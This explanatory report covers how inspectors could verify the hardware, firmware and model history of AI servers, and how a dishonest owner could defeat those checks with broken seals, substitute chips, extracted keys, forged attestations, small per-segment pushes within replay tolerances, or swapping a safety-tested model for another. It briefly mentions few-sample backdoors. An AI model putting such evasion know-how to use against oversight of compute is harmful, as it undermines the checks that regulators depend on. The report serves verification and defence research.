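Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States tested 244 kinds of seal. One practised person with simple tools could defeat a typical seal in under a minute, and the average time was about a minute and a half. These times exclude practice, and the team didn't have to get past guards, but the hardware's owner has plenty of time to practise and doesn't have to break into the building.

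Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think seals could still help because it would be hard to defeat them on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing. Mistakes would be a bigger problem for the attacker than time. At a minute per seal, one person could defeat two seals on each of 1,000 servers in about 33 hours. But if one attempt in a hundred leaves a visible mark, about 20 of those 2,000 seals would be marked. To detect the tampering, an inspector would still have to look at one of the 20 and recognise the mark.

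Electronic seals also record when a case was opened. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals that send pulses of light through a loop of optical fibre and store the date and time whenever the loop opens or closes. On the example server, the seal's memory might show an opening at 10:05 on 12 June and a closing at 11:40. The inspector could compare these times with the delta certificate. A second opening that week would need an explanation. The seal would not record the July change to firmware C, because the owner could load it over the network without opening the case.

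Cameras can show who opened the case and what they did. Petrie and Aarne point out that data centres usually have cameras already, but the owner controls the recordings. Aarne, in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, suggests tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could access and entry controls they could verify. Such a camera could number each image and sign it with a key the owner can't reach, which would expose edited or missing footage. These measures wouldn't help if a technician blocked the view or someone put a photograph of the undisturbed server room in front of the lens. Aarne notes that industry hasn't standardised much of this technology, which makes it hard for a law or treaty to require it.

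### Sealed enclosures that someone has to repair

Unlike a seal on the case, which protects one opening, a sealed enclosure surrounds the hardware on every side and can check itself for damage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which puts an AI chip and a second processor that monitors the chip's use inside one enclosure. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the private key that signs the chip's reports. It can also disable the chip permanently, for example by blowing many tiny fuses.

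Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to detect a break-in. A conductive mesh in the enclosure's walls changes electrical resistance when someone cuts it. Radio signals inside the enclosure change when someone inserts a metal probe. Sensors like these need a battery to keep working when the owner turns off the power.

Alternatively, the chip can derive its key from the exact electrical properties of the mesh. Cutting the mesh changes those properties, so the chip can no longer produce its key. This method needs no battery, but generating the key might take seconds, during which an attacker might finish the attack. Active sensors can respond within milliseconds, so the two methods work better together.

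For inspections, an enclosure that only shows damage may be enough. It is also simpler to build, because it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne think the erasing and disabling versions are necessary when the enclosure must prevent future misuse, for instance by an owner who no longer cares about getting caught. They expect that states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

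The enclosure also has to let out a lot of heat, up to 1,200 watts from one Nvidia B200. Air cooling needs openings, which someone could put tools through. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam that leaves no straight path to the chip. In a liquid-cooled server, the liquid inside the enclosure could stay in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

Repairs are a harder problem, because accelerators break and Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody ever reopen an enclosure. A large enclosure is quicker to design, since it can fit a standard rack and doesn't have to follow the shape of each board, but it is more likely to contain something that needs fixing. Suppose, for illustration, that each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing within a year, and that failures are independent.

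| Accelerators in the enclosure | Chance that at least one fails within a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 72 | 98% |

If each accelerator had its own enclosure, the technician in June could replace the whole sealed unit and record it like any other new board. If all eight shared one enclosure, the technician would have to break it open to replace a single board. If opening it erased the signing key, the inspector would have to come back, check all eight boards and register the server again. An owner might reasonably refuse a design that required a new inspection after every repair.

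One answer is to install spares. If the owner put ten accelerators in the enclosure and needed only eight, the chance of at least eight still working after a year would be about 99% on the same assumptions. But the owner would have bought two expensive accelerators that may do nothing. Petrie and Aarne expect spares to work better when all the accelerators connect through a central switch, as in Nvidia's NVL72, than in the grids that Google uses for its chips, where one failure can disrupt the routes between the others.

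A false alarm would also harm an honest owner. If a failed fan set off a temperature sensor meant to detect attacks, and this disabled the accelerator, the owner would lose the hardware and the history would contain an event that looked like tampering. One of Petrie and Aarne's design goals is therefore to keep false alarms rare. They also suggest that accelerators send frequent "all OK" signals, so that someone can investigate when an accelerator's signals stop.

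### Recognising a chip without its key

An attacker with excellent equipment might copy an accelerator's private key into another chip. An inspector would then see a valid certificate in slot 3, but the report would come from the wrong chip.

Small manufacturing differences offer another way to identify chips. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested a program that makes the processing units of a GPU race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter depends partly on these differences, so it can serve as a fingerprint. The program uses a starting number, called a seed, to vary the timing of each round, so different seeds produce different fingerprints on the same GPU.

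Using a new seed for each check stops an owner from reusing an old answer, as a nonce does. Before the manufacturer sells a chip, it runs the program with many secret seeds and stores the results. The verifier later sends one unused seed and compares the chip's answer with the stored result. Monthly checks for five years would need 60 seeds. If the manufacturer ran each seed eight times, registration would take about 23 minutes per chip at the 2.9 seconds per run that Tee and Happel measured.

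Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 GPUs from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, which gave 480 runs. They used eight runs per GPU and seed for registration and kept two for testing. For each test run, they looked for the most similar registered fingerprint.

| Test | Correct GPU found | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
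| The better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5–100% |

This result is promising, but the test was small, and every GPU in it was already in the register, so the closest match could always be the right answer. A board that someone secretly puts in slot 3 might not be in the register, and the closest match would still be some registered GPU. The inspector would therefore need a limit on how much two fingerprints can differ and still count as a match. A limit that is too strict would fail original boards on a bad run, while one that is too loose would let substitutes pass.

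Tee and Happel also haven't shown that the fingerprints stay the same for years, or after transport, power cycles and changes in temperature. A history that runs from March to September depends on that stability. It is unknown whether an owner could simulate a chip fast enough to fake its answers. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprint programs, so that an owner who has learned to fake one can't be sure which will come next.

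Two other studies measured how long each processing unit takes to reach the GPU's cache, a small fast memory. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compares two L40 GPUs with almost identical average times of 277.5 and 277.8 processor cycles. When the times were mapped unit by unit, the two maps had a correlation of only 0.63, and a classifier told the GPUs apart every time. Part of the difference comes from which units are disabled, because each L40 uses only 142 of the 144 on its chip. Two GPUs are too few to show that every L40 in a large data centre would have a distinct map.

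*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports that its maps of two newer GPUs hardly changed under heavy memory use, with correlations above 0.999 within a run. This is some evidence of stability, but it doesn't cover months of wear. The two GPUs were also different products, so the study's data don't show that the method can distinguish two GPUs of the same model.

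For now, a fingerprint is useful as an extra field in the inspection record. If a board's key and fingerprint both match in September, the owner would have had to defeat two very different checks to replace it secretly. If only the key matches, the inspector should repeat the fingerprint run before accusing anyone.

### How many machines to check

Inspectors can't open every machine in a large company, so they check a sample. Suppose a company has 10,000 servers, someone has altered 100 of them, and an inspector checks 300 at random. Each altered server has a 97% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 100 are left out is about 0.97 to the power of 100, or a little under 5%, so the inspector finds at least one about 95% of the time.

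The same sample is much weaker against a small number of alterations. With only 10 altered servers, all of them escape about 74% of the time, so the inspector finds one in only 26% of cases. Reaching 95% would take a sample of about 2,600 servers. In formal terms, with N servers, A of them altered and n in the sample, the exact probability is

P(at least one found) = 1 − C(N − A, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n servers from N.

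These figures apply only if the inspector recognises every altered server checked. An inspector could miss a skilfully replaced seal or a hidden wire. If each altered server in the sample has an independent chance of being missed, the results for 300 checks are as follows.

| Altered servers | Inspector recognises all | Recognises half | Recognises one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 78% | 45% |
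| 10 | 26% | 14% | 6% |

An inspector who recognises only half of the alterations can bring the chance of finding at least one of the 100 altered servers back to 95% by checking about 590 servers instead of 300.

But the owner may have altered all 100 in the same way, so that the inspector's method recognises either all of them or none. Suppose the method has a 50% chance of working on this kind of alteration. The chance of finding an altered server in a sample of 300 then falls to about 48%, and checking all 10,000 servers would raise it only to 50%. Using a second method on some servers would help more than using the first on all of them. For example, the inspector might take fingerprints of 300 servers and remove the heat sinks from 20.

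More checks produce more false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest servers, a sample of 300 honest servers would produce about three false alarms. The inspector needs a slower, more reliable follow-up check for flagged servers, and the record should include both the alarm and the follow-up result.

The owner must not be able to predict which servers will be inspected. The inspector can ask for a signed list of all 10,000 servers, then draw the random numbers and go straight to the chosen servers. With a day's notice, an owner might repair the altered machines or swap them for clean ones. The draw can't include servers that the owner left off the list. Ansari describes proposals for chip registries that would follow each chip from the factory to its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. With such a registry, the inspector could compare the owner's list with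 the chips the owner is supposed to have.

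## How can changes to the model be recorded?

In September the inspector could find the declared boards, the approved firmware and unbroken seals, even though the server runs a different model than it did in March. The August fine-tuning changed only files on a disk. Even if the server were set up to measure those files, the measurements would show only that the files had changed, not how or why.

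### What counts as a change

Several parts of an AI system affect its behaviour, and a hash of the main weights file covers just one of them.

| Part | Example of a change | Effect on the hash of the weights file |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tuning on new data | New hash |
| Adapter | Adding a small file of extra weights | None, unless the hash covers that file too |
| Compression | Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 | New hash, although nobody retrained the model |
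| System prompt | Deleting a standing instruction to refuse certain requests | None |
| Filters | Switching off a program that screens the answers | None |
| Tool permissions | Letting the model send email | None |
| Stored memory | Adding notes from earlier conversations | None |

*AI Identity* treats two deployments of the same weights as one model, even if they behave differently. It assigns prompts, tools and credentials to a separate level, the agent, and finds most identity-related weaknesses there. For example, someone can insert new instructions into a prompt without changing the model.

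Adapters are easy to overlook. A common fine-tuning method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set, the adapter, which the system loads alongside them. If the owner used LoRA in August, the main weights file would still be identical to the one from March. An inspector who hashed only that file would conclude that nobody had fine-tuned the model.

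### Manifests and provenance

The owner can cover all these parts with a manifest, a signed list of the system's files and their hashes. The August manifest might contain these lines:

- **Previous manifest:** its hash
- **Weights and tokenizer:** one hash for each file
- **Adapter:** the hash of the new file
- **System prompt, filter settings and tool permissions:** one hash each
- **Reason:** fine-tuned on customer-service conversations

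The verifier can compare this manifest with the July one line by line and see that only the adapter changed. Stored memory doesn't fit well in a manifest because it can change with every conversation. The owner could list the rules for what the system may store and log a hash of the memory every hour.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a specification for signing models in this way. The signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. A valid signature shows that the files are the same ones the signer signed, but not how the signer made them.

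Provenance records document how a program or model was made. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for ordinary software, describes a signed statement that links a finished program to its source code and the service that built it. At the higher levels, the build service signs the statement, so the programmer can't write a false one. An AI bill of materials similarly lists a model's components, such as its training data and settings.

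*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that creates such a bill during training. An engineer submits the model, data and settings, and the system runs the training, records the hashes and signs the bill. Outsiders can then check the signature and compare the files with the hashes. The prototype handles only classification and regression on tables and images, so it is far from being able to fine-tune a large language model. If the server's owner also ran the training system, separating the engineer from the system that signs would offer little protection.

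Many developers publish a model card, which describes a model's training data, intended uses and test results. *AI Identity* points out that no cryptographic link connects the card to the model a company runs.

### One flipped bit and a full retraining

If the weights hash in the August manifest differs from the earlier ones, the hash doesn't show whether the cause was one flipped bit, an afternoon of fine-tuning or a completely different model.

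A verifier with both sets of weights could subtract one from the other to measure the change, but even a small change may be harmful. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a few data points were enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. To judge the August change, the verifier needs to know how the owner produced the new weights from the old ones.

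### A chained record of every training step

Fine-tuning consists of many small steps, each of which adjusts the weights using a batch of examples. The framework in *AuditableLLM* (2025), mentioned earlier, logs every one of them. Each record contains an identifier, a description of the update, a hash of the change in the weights, the previous record's hash and a timestamp. In the notation used earlier,

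hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ H(description ‖ hash of the change ‖ time))

An auditor with access to the intermediate weights can check not only the chain but also that each logged change matches the real one.

The developers tested the framework on a language model with about 1 billion parameters, fine-tuning it with LoRA on a workstation with a consumer graphics card. Logging added 3.4 milliseconds per step and slowed training by 5.7%. A thousand records took 0.61 megabytes of storage, and checking them took about 0.04 seconds. In 60 trials with deleted, reordered or corrupted records, the check found the first bad record every time, as expected with a hash chain.

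The overhead figures may not apply to full fine-tuning. Computing hashes accounted for 97% of the added time, and adapters usually contain less than 1% of a model's parameters. Logging changes to all the weights would therefore mean hashing more than 100 times as much data at each step. An owner could reduce the overhead by logging every hundredth step, but the record would then be less detailed.

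The same log can record unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a model, for example after a customer requests it. The entry shows that the owner made an update and called it a deletion, but not that the data's influence was actually removed. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) argues that even retraining a model from scratch can't demonstrate unlearning to an outsider.

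*AuditableLLM* assumes that the company performs the updates correctly but may later try to hide or change the records. The framework doesn't prevent a dishonest company from training the model offline and then inventing a history that fits the final weights. To address this, the paper suggests adding outside timestamps, attested hardware or evidence from the training itself.

### Shavit's snapshots

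Yonadav Shavit's proposal in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) makes the chips collect some of that evidence. It is meant for checking rules on large training runs, including rules between countries, and works as follows:

1. At unpredictable times, firmware on each AI chip takes a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory and stores its hash.
2. The developer keeps the snapshots and a training transcript, which contains the code, the settings, the data in the order of use, and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights from various points in the run).
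3. An inspector chooses some chips and reads their stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer supplies the matching snapshot and shows where it belongs in the transcript.
5. The inspector re-runs some segments of the training, each from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results with the transcript.

If the developer can't explain a hash, the chip may have held a model that the developer never declared. The owner can't hide such a model by leaving an entry out of a log, because the chip makes the record. The owner also can't load a declared model just before each snapshot, because the snapshots happen at unpredictable times.

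The proposal assumes about 0.1 snapshots per chip per day. If the snapshots occur independently and at random, the chance that at least one falls within a training run is as follows.

| Training run | Expected snapshots | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 8 accelerators for 6 hours | 0.2 | 18% |
| 8 accelerators for 1 day | 0.8 | 55% |
| 8 accelerators for 1 week | 5.6 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 accelerators for 30 days | 3,000 | Almost certain |

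A short fine-tuning run on the example server could easily go unrecorded, and Shavit leaves small-scale training out of scope. However, if the owner then ran the fine-tuned model on the same server for weeks, later snapshots would probably include the new weights. The owner could avoid this by moving the model to unmonitored chips.

The idea of re-running segments comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), in which a developer periodically logs the weights and the data used, and a verifier repeats parts of the training. The paper defines dishonest spoofing as producing a false record with less computation than real training takes. That definition suits a cheat who claims to have trained a model that someone else paid to train, but an owner hiding what happened in August might willingly use more computation on the false record than on the training. Ansari judged in April 2026 that both the original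 method and Shavit's transcripts still require research and development.

### Why honest re-runs differ

If the inspector repeats a segment with the same code and data, the final weights may still differ slightly from the developer's. Computers round numbers after most calculations, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding 4 and rounding gives 1,000 again.
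- 1,000 + (4 + 4): the second sum is 8. Adding it to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Real chips keep more digits, but a GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. Donaghy and colleagues list other causes. Some chips round once when they multiply and then add, while others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Chips can also draw different random numbers from the same seed. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that small discrepancies can accumulate over a training run and lead to different weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) checks a transcript piece by piece so that differences have less time to grow.

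The inspector also needs a tolerance, a limit on how much the results may differ. *SciCheck* (2026) measures the error in a segment as

error = ‖re-run end − claimed end‖ / ‖re-run end − start‖

The bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. The formula divides the gap between the two results by the distance the weights moved during the re-run. To set the tolerance, the verifier re-runs segments of its own honest training, takes the largest error and multiplies it by a safety margin. With a largest error of 0.1% and a margin of 3, the tolerance would be 0.3%, as long as that is above a fixed minimum.

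### What a cheat could hide

The owner could push the weights towards a hidden goal in every segment by 0.29% of the segment's normal movement. Every segment would pass, because each re-run starts from a checkpoint that already includes the earlier pushes. After 1,000 segments, the pushes could add up to 2.9 times the normal movement in one segment, if the rest of the training doesn't undo them. The inspector could look for errors that all point in the same direction, but *SciCheck*'s rule depends only on their size.

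A tighter tolerance leaves less room for this but makes false accusations more likely. *OVIG* (2026) describes another check that compares gradients, which determine how each step changes the weights. This check also allows for normal numerical variation, so it has the same tradeoff.

Cheating with data is harder to catch, because the owner could give the inspector code and data designed to pass a re-run while hiding their real purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tests for this as an unsolved research problem. It also distinguishes declared from undeclared chip use. Re-running the declared August training can't reveal a second, undeclared run, so inspectors would need to account for the chips' total use, for example by comparing declared work with power measurements.

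### Removing the tolerance

If a re-run gave the same bits, the inspector could reject any difference. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, built software that fixes the order of additions and removes the other causes of variation. They used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, and published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on a CPU or on an Nvidia or Apple GPU and compare it bit by bit with the published run.

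Checking the whole run on one computer isn't feasible, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps. The fixed order also slows the run somewhat. *OVIG* describes bit-exact replay as difficult to deploy in training that companies have optimised for speed. Open-1B is also small by current standards.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies exact replay to fine-tuning by a company that the customer doesn't trust. In their tests, 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters gave identical results when repeated. The company seals its records with hashes before the auditor picks random steps to check, so it can't correct only the steps that will be checked. Each checkpoint must include the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data, because the next step depends on all of them.

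Exact replay only checks the steps that the auditor repeats. Suppose the August fine-tuning took 200 steps and the auditor repeats 10. The chances of picking at least one altered step are as follows.

| Altered steps out of 200 | Chance of picking at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 41% |

If a single step was altered, the auditor would need to check 190 steps for a 95% chance of picking it. The chance of detection can be higher, because the auditor starts from the last checkpoint before a chosen step and may repeat the altered step on the way.

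Xia and colleagues tried to catch more tampering by checking suspicious training steps more often. They ranked steps by how unusual the company's reported changes in model error and update sizes were. In runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, this flagged 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates.

On a smaller model, the guided audit was 49% and 67% faster than purely random checking in two tests with altered learning rates. It was 38% slower in a third test, where the skipped updates all fell outside the suspicious group. All three comparisons set the number of checks using knowledge of which steps were altered, which a real auditor wouldn't have. A dishonest owner could also report smooth, unremarkable figures, so random checks are still needed.

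Replay can show that the owner followed the declared procedure, but not that the procedure was safe. If the owner openly committed to a harmful dataset and trained on it correctly, every step would pass, so someone still has to examine the data. Xia and colleagues exclude this case from their threat model.

### Who gets to see the model?

The auditor in *ReplayAudit* may inspect the model, the checkpoints and the training examples. A customer who owns the data might accept that, but a company is unlikely to give a foreign inspector its most valuable weights.

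Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a group of computers on which the inspector can re-run the training without taking away the developer's secrets. If the developer controlled the cluster, it could fake the results, and an inspector with sole control could copy the model. Baker and colleagues consider that clusters both sides can physically secure still need to be built.

Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid this problem. These cryptographic proofs convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses them to show that a model was trained from a public starting model, with a declared training program and a dataset whose hash the owner had committed to. *OVIG* says that current proof systems require too much computation for routine training of large models, though an owner might use one for a small adapter.

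The training could also run in a trusted execution environment that signs a description of the training. According to Petrie and Aarne, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on such records. A signed record would reveal less than a full re-run and require less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but the verifier would have to trust the hardware in the owner's building.

A sensible first step for the August fine-tuning would be to sign a manifest, keep a chained log, and save the checkpoints and data in case of a dispute. The inspector could then ask to have a few random segments of the training re-run in a controlled room. Re-running all of it would make sense only if the stakes were very high.

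### Tying a safety test to one model

Safety evaluations test, for example, whether a model helps with dangerous requests. If the evaluation report names only the product, the owner could have a version that refuses such requests tested and then run a different version under the same name.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a procedure that connects the result to the tested model:

1. The developer and the auditor load the model, the test code and the test questions into a trusted execution environment.
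2. The environment runs the test.
3. It signs the result, which then goes into a public registry where users can check it.

The developer doesn't have to show the auditor the weights, and the auditor can keep the questions secret, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests. A prototype ran typical tests on Llama-3.1, an openly available model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also describes evaluation without direct access to the weights as a possible use of secure hardware.

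For a configuration history, a signed test result should contain the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. If the result identifies the model only by a hash of its weights, the owner could remove a safety filter the next day and still show a valid certificate. It would be better to test the complete system and include the hash of its manifest. If the server will run compressed weights, the test should use them too, since compression can change some answers.

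The verifier then has to know that the server runs the tested model. A measurement taken when the model loads can show this, as described earlier. Alternatively, the inspector can recompute some of the server's logged answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that answers from Nvidia hardware can be reproduced exactly, without slowing the server, if the software avoids one class of operations whose order varies. The owner has to record details such as the type of chip and the exact weights in their compressed form. Tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could check a sample, however many answers the server gives. The method is meant to catch an owner who misreports a percentage of the work, so it could miss a handful of false entries.

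Any change to the manifest ends the link between the evaluation and the system. The August fine-tuning may have made the model safer, more dangerous or neither, but the March score is for the earlier weights. A strict rule would require a full evaluation after every change, including a corrected typo in the system prompt. A regulator might instead require a full evaluation for new weights, adapters, filters or tools, and a shorter one for small edits to the prompt. The owner shouldn't decide which edits are small.

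Suppose the server passed its evaluation on 1 March, loaded the fine-tuned model on 20 August and passed a new evaluation on 28 August. The history should list both results with their manifest hashes and show that the server ran an untested model for eight days.

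## How can an owner falsify or evade the record?

The history can list the server's eight untested days in August only if the server reported the model it actually loaded. A dishonest owner can prevent accurate reporting in several ways. One leaves an obvious gap in the record, while the others leave a record that looks complete.

| What the owner does | How the record looks | What could expose it |
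|---|---|---|
| Leaves out an event | Complete and consistent | Restart counts and journey measurements |
| Leaves out a whole server | Complete and consistent | A chip registry, or the site's power and network use |
| Lets a clean server answer for another | Valid signature and fresh nonce, but from the wrong machine | The device identities recorded in March |
| Feeds false data to the measuring component | Valid signature on a false measurement | Re-running some of the server's work |
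| Signs with an extracted key | Valid signature on any measurement the owner likes | The same identity in use twice, or a chip fingerprint that doesn't match |
| Refuses to answer | A gap with a known start and end | The gap itself |

An owner could also show different logs to different readers, but witnesses can catch this, as described earlier. Refusing takes the least skill. The other options take more work because the false record has to agree with whatever the verifier can learn elsewhere.

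### Missing machines and borrowed identities

When the owner left the July firmware change out of the log, the TPM's restart count didn't match the log. An undeclared server creates no such mismatch. It has no March baseline, and the verifier doesn't expect reports from it, so their absence wouldn't reveal the server.

The chip registry described earlier could reveal undeclared servers. If manufacturers' records show that a company bought 80,400 accelerators and its 10,000 declared servers contain 80,000, the company has to account for the other 400, enough for 50 more servers. Ansari rates such a registry as feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023. The registry could still lose track of accelerators that reached the owner through undeclared resale in another country.

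The owner could instead let a clean server answer for a modified one, as described earlier. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found a related weakness in attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the research covered seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and that with all seven, a user could check a legitimate server and still send data to a malicious one. The weakness affected systems in use, including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

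Users of such services usually want to reach any approved server, whereas an inspector wants a particular one. This makes the inspector's problem easier, because the verifier recorded eight device identities in March and can reject answers from any other accelerator. The owner could keep those eight accelerators clean and do the secret work on eight that the verifier has never seen, but would then have to hide a whole server again.

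### Genuine signatures on false measurements

A root of trust relies on the rest of the chip to report changes (see the section on journey measurements). If the accelerator's main firmware loads C but reports B, the signed report will show B and the journey measurement will be wrong too. CHIPS Alliance also considers a version of this threat in which someone changes correct measurements in transit to Caliptra.

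The verifier can't detect either kind of deception from the report alone. It also needs evidence of what the accelerator did, such as a sample of the server's answers to re-run. Re-running them can expose C if C changed the answers, but not if C only switched off a usage limit, because the answers would then be the same as under B.

### Refusing to answer

An owner might decide that a gap in the record does less harm than a true report. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or the rules could make refusal itself a violation. The second is simpler because nobody has to establish what happened during the gap.

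The rules still have to allow for reports missed because of broken cables and failed boards. Suppose each server may miss 1% of its daily reports. Between 1 March and 1 September, a server could then miss just under two days of reports, which is not enough to hide the four days on which the server ran firmware C. But if the 1% applies only to the company's 10,000 servers combined, the owner could keep 100 of them silent for the whole six months. The verifier therefore needs a limit for each server as well as one for the total.

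### What one extracted key can do

An owner who extracts an accelerator's signing key can use an ordinary computer to sign any measurements they choose, along with the verifier's latest nonce. The firmware version and the journey measurement are values in the signed message, so the owner can make them up. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, notes in a discussion of Intel's processors that a verifier can't tell whether a report was signed with a compromised key.

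The damage from an extracted key depends on what the verifier accepts. Many cloud customers want proof only that some genuine, up-to-date chip is running their software. With one extracted key, an owner could forge that proof for any number of them, because each would see a valid certificate and none would see the reports sent to the others. Engineers call this a "break once, run everywhere" attack.

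The inspector's list from March makes a single key much less useful. The key from slot 3 can authenticate only the accelerator in slot 3. To falsify all of the server's reports, the owner would need eight accelerator keys and the TPM's key. Doing the same for 1,000 servers would take 9,000 keys.

Once a manufacturer learns that someone has extracted a key, it can revoke the key's certificate, and verifiers that check for revocation will reject later reports signed with that key. Until the certificate is revoked, verifiers will accept false reports. The manufacturer might discover the extraction because reports come from two places under the same identity, or because a device's reset count jumps from 47 to 52 and then returns to 48. An owner could avoid both signs by using the key in only one place and reporting plausible counts.

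Revoking a key also casts doubt on old reports. Suppose NVIDIA revokes the slot 3 key in October and nobody knows when the owner extracted it. Every report since the last trustworthy inspection is suspect, even if most are true. A witnessed log limits the problem, because an owner who extracted the key in July couldn't use it to insert a report into April's part of the log.

A leaked key may also harm an honest owner. The H100's device identity key is permanent, so if it leaked and NVIDIA revoked it, the accelerator could no longer prove its state. Caliptra's identities are renewable, and according to CHIPS Alliance, an old identity can go on an ordinary revocation list without tying the chip's next owner to it.

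A dishonest owner could also use the possibility of a leak as an excuse. If a genuine report showed firmware C in July, the owner might claim that a thief had forged the report. A rule requiring owners to report suspected thefts immediately would make this excuse less convincing if the owner first raised it after an accusation.

### What the makers exclude

Whether an owner can extract a key depends partly on which attacks the chip's makers tried to stop. NVIDIA's threat model includes an adversary who controls the host but excludes one who opens the chip's package. Gu and colleagues explain that probing the connections inside a modern GPU is difficult and likely to destroy the chip, because they are dense and lie under several protective layers.

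NVIDIA's threat model also inherits the CPU makers' assumptions, because the GPU has to work with a protected virtual machine on the CPU. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises this virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection as well. Most of the relevant GPU firmware is closed, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the product meets its threat model.

Caliptra's threat model gives the attacker full access to the circuit board and to the chip's outer pins and connectors. It includes attempts to disturb the chip with extreme temperatures or electromagnetic radiation and to learn secrets from its power use. For the most valuable secrets, it assumes that the attacker controls all the replaceable software on the chip, including Caliptra's own. It excludes attacks that require removing the package lid, and it leaves factory security, which CHIPS Alliance calls critical,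 to the manufacturer. Someone who copied a chip's secrets at the factory would not need to open the package.

These exclusions make sense for a cloud customer who worries mainly about hackers and dishonest administrators. They are a bigger problem for an inspector, because the owner has the server for months and can choose when to open it.

In 2025, university researchers with physical access to servers used equipment costing under $1,000 to defeat attestation on Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and through them NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*). According to SecurityWeek, researchers behind a separate attack that year thought rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians or law enforcement might use such methods. A dishonest owner would have a better opportunity than any of them.

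Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind were outside their threat models. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement named after the attack, Intel maintained this position for its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6. AMD plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel does offer an optional integrity mode on newer Xeons that can add protection against some related attacks.

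The problem remained in September 2026. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes a new attack that researchers at three universities and Google carried out with equipment costing under $200. They could forge attestations on Intel's TDX, but the attack had a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP. A simple software update can't fix the weakness because it is in the hardware. Both companies again said the attack was outside their threat models because it required physical access.

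In October 2026 Intel announced that it would drop SGX, an older technology that protects parts of a program, after the next generation of Xeons, and that it would concentrate on TDX. *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Intel plans to improve TDX's attestation but has given no date. Intel did not cite security as its reason for dropping SGX.

For now, a matching report from an unguarded server is good evidence that no remote attacker or careless owner has changed the configuration. It is much weaker evidence if the owner is willing to open the case.

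### Three kinds of adversary

How much this weakness matters depends on who the owner is. Ansari proposes a standard of protection for each of the three tiers of adversary introduced earlier.

| Adversary | Likely attacks | Standard of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting duties | Modified firmware, disguised workloads and flaws in licence checks | Evading the rules costs more than following them |
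| Well-funded groups outside government | Physical attacks on selected chips | Evading the rules costs more than following them |
| States | Laboratory attacks on single chips, and backdoors added during design or manufacture | Attacks leave evidence that inspectors can find |

Ansari thinks existing techniques such as signed firmware and secure boot can in principle guard against tampering by companies, but the published attack costs make this less certain. At $200 each, attack devices for 10,000 servers would cost $2 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. However, the company would also need skilled people who kept quiet, and if inspectors found the devices, it would struggle to claim they were there by accident.

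Ansari prefers tamper evidence to tamper-proofing when the adversary is a state, partly because attacks on single chips don't scale to thousands. Inspectors could look for signs of an attack by visiting the site, cutting open suspect chips or comparing the owner's chips with a registry.

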